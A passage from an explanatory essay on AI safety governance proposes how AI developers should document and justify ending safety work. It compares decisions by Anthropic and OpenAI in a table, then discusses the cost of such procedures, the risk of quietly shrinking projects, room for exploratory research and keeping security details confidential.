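- The conditions for reopening the matter: the company will resume the reviews if the filter starts catching fewer than 80% of planted cases or someone reports a serious miss. It will reconsider before each new model release, and in six months at the latest.

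Someone who disagrees can now object to a specific claim, for example by arguing that 830 harmful conversations a month is too many. If the two reviewers are working on a product six months later, anyone who reads the page can see that the company didn't do what it planned.

The table applies the same five headings to two decisions described earlier.

| | Anthropic postpones extreme-security research, May 2026 | OpenAI removes persuasion from its framework, April 2025 |
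|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Expected more safety from ordinary security work, but gave no figures | Judged that persuasion didn't meet its criteria for severe harm |
| Residual risk | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Who takes over | Anthropic kept the project | Usage policies and misuse investigations |
| Use of freed effort | Ordinary security improvements | Not stated |
| What would reopen it | A new deadline of 30 September | Not stated |

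Anthropic's explanation is much better than OpenAI's, though it leaves out an important detail, which is how much more exposed its models were during the delay. OpenAI gave no way to check whether its decision was still right as models became more persuasive.

OpenAI promises to publish within 30 days its reasons for material changes to the Governance Framework. But a company can close a team or a project without changing its framework, so those decisions would need a separate rule.

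### What these procedures cost

A page like the one above might take a day to write, including checking the figures. That is reasonable for a decision about two people's work for a year, but too long for one about a two-week experiment. A company could require the full version only when it drops more than, say, three months of one person's work, or the last safeguard against a particular risk.

Managers could get around such a limit by shrinking a project gradually, or by moving its staff elsewhere without announcing that it had ended. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never received its promised computing power, and a rule covering only formal closures would not have applied. A company should therefore require a reason for any large cut in a project's staff or computing power, even if the project keeps its name.

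Strict gates may also end research that would have produced something unexpected. PharmaTimes cites a 2012 paper which found that serendipity contributed wholly or partly to 24% of drugs on the market and 35% of cancer drugs. To allow for such discoveries, a safety team could reserve a fixed share of its time for exploratory work, without requiring a practical result from each project.

Developers sometimes need to keep security details secret, because an honest account of residual risk could help attackers find weaknesses. Anthropic removes sensitive details from the public version of its roadmap but gives the full text to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A developer could likewise share its full reasons for ending safety work internally, while publishing the subject, the person responsible and the review date. Outsiders would still have to trust that the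 unpublished reasons were sound, unless the company let independent evaluators read them.
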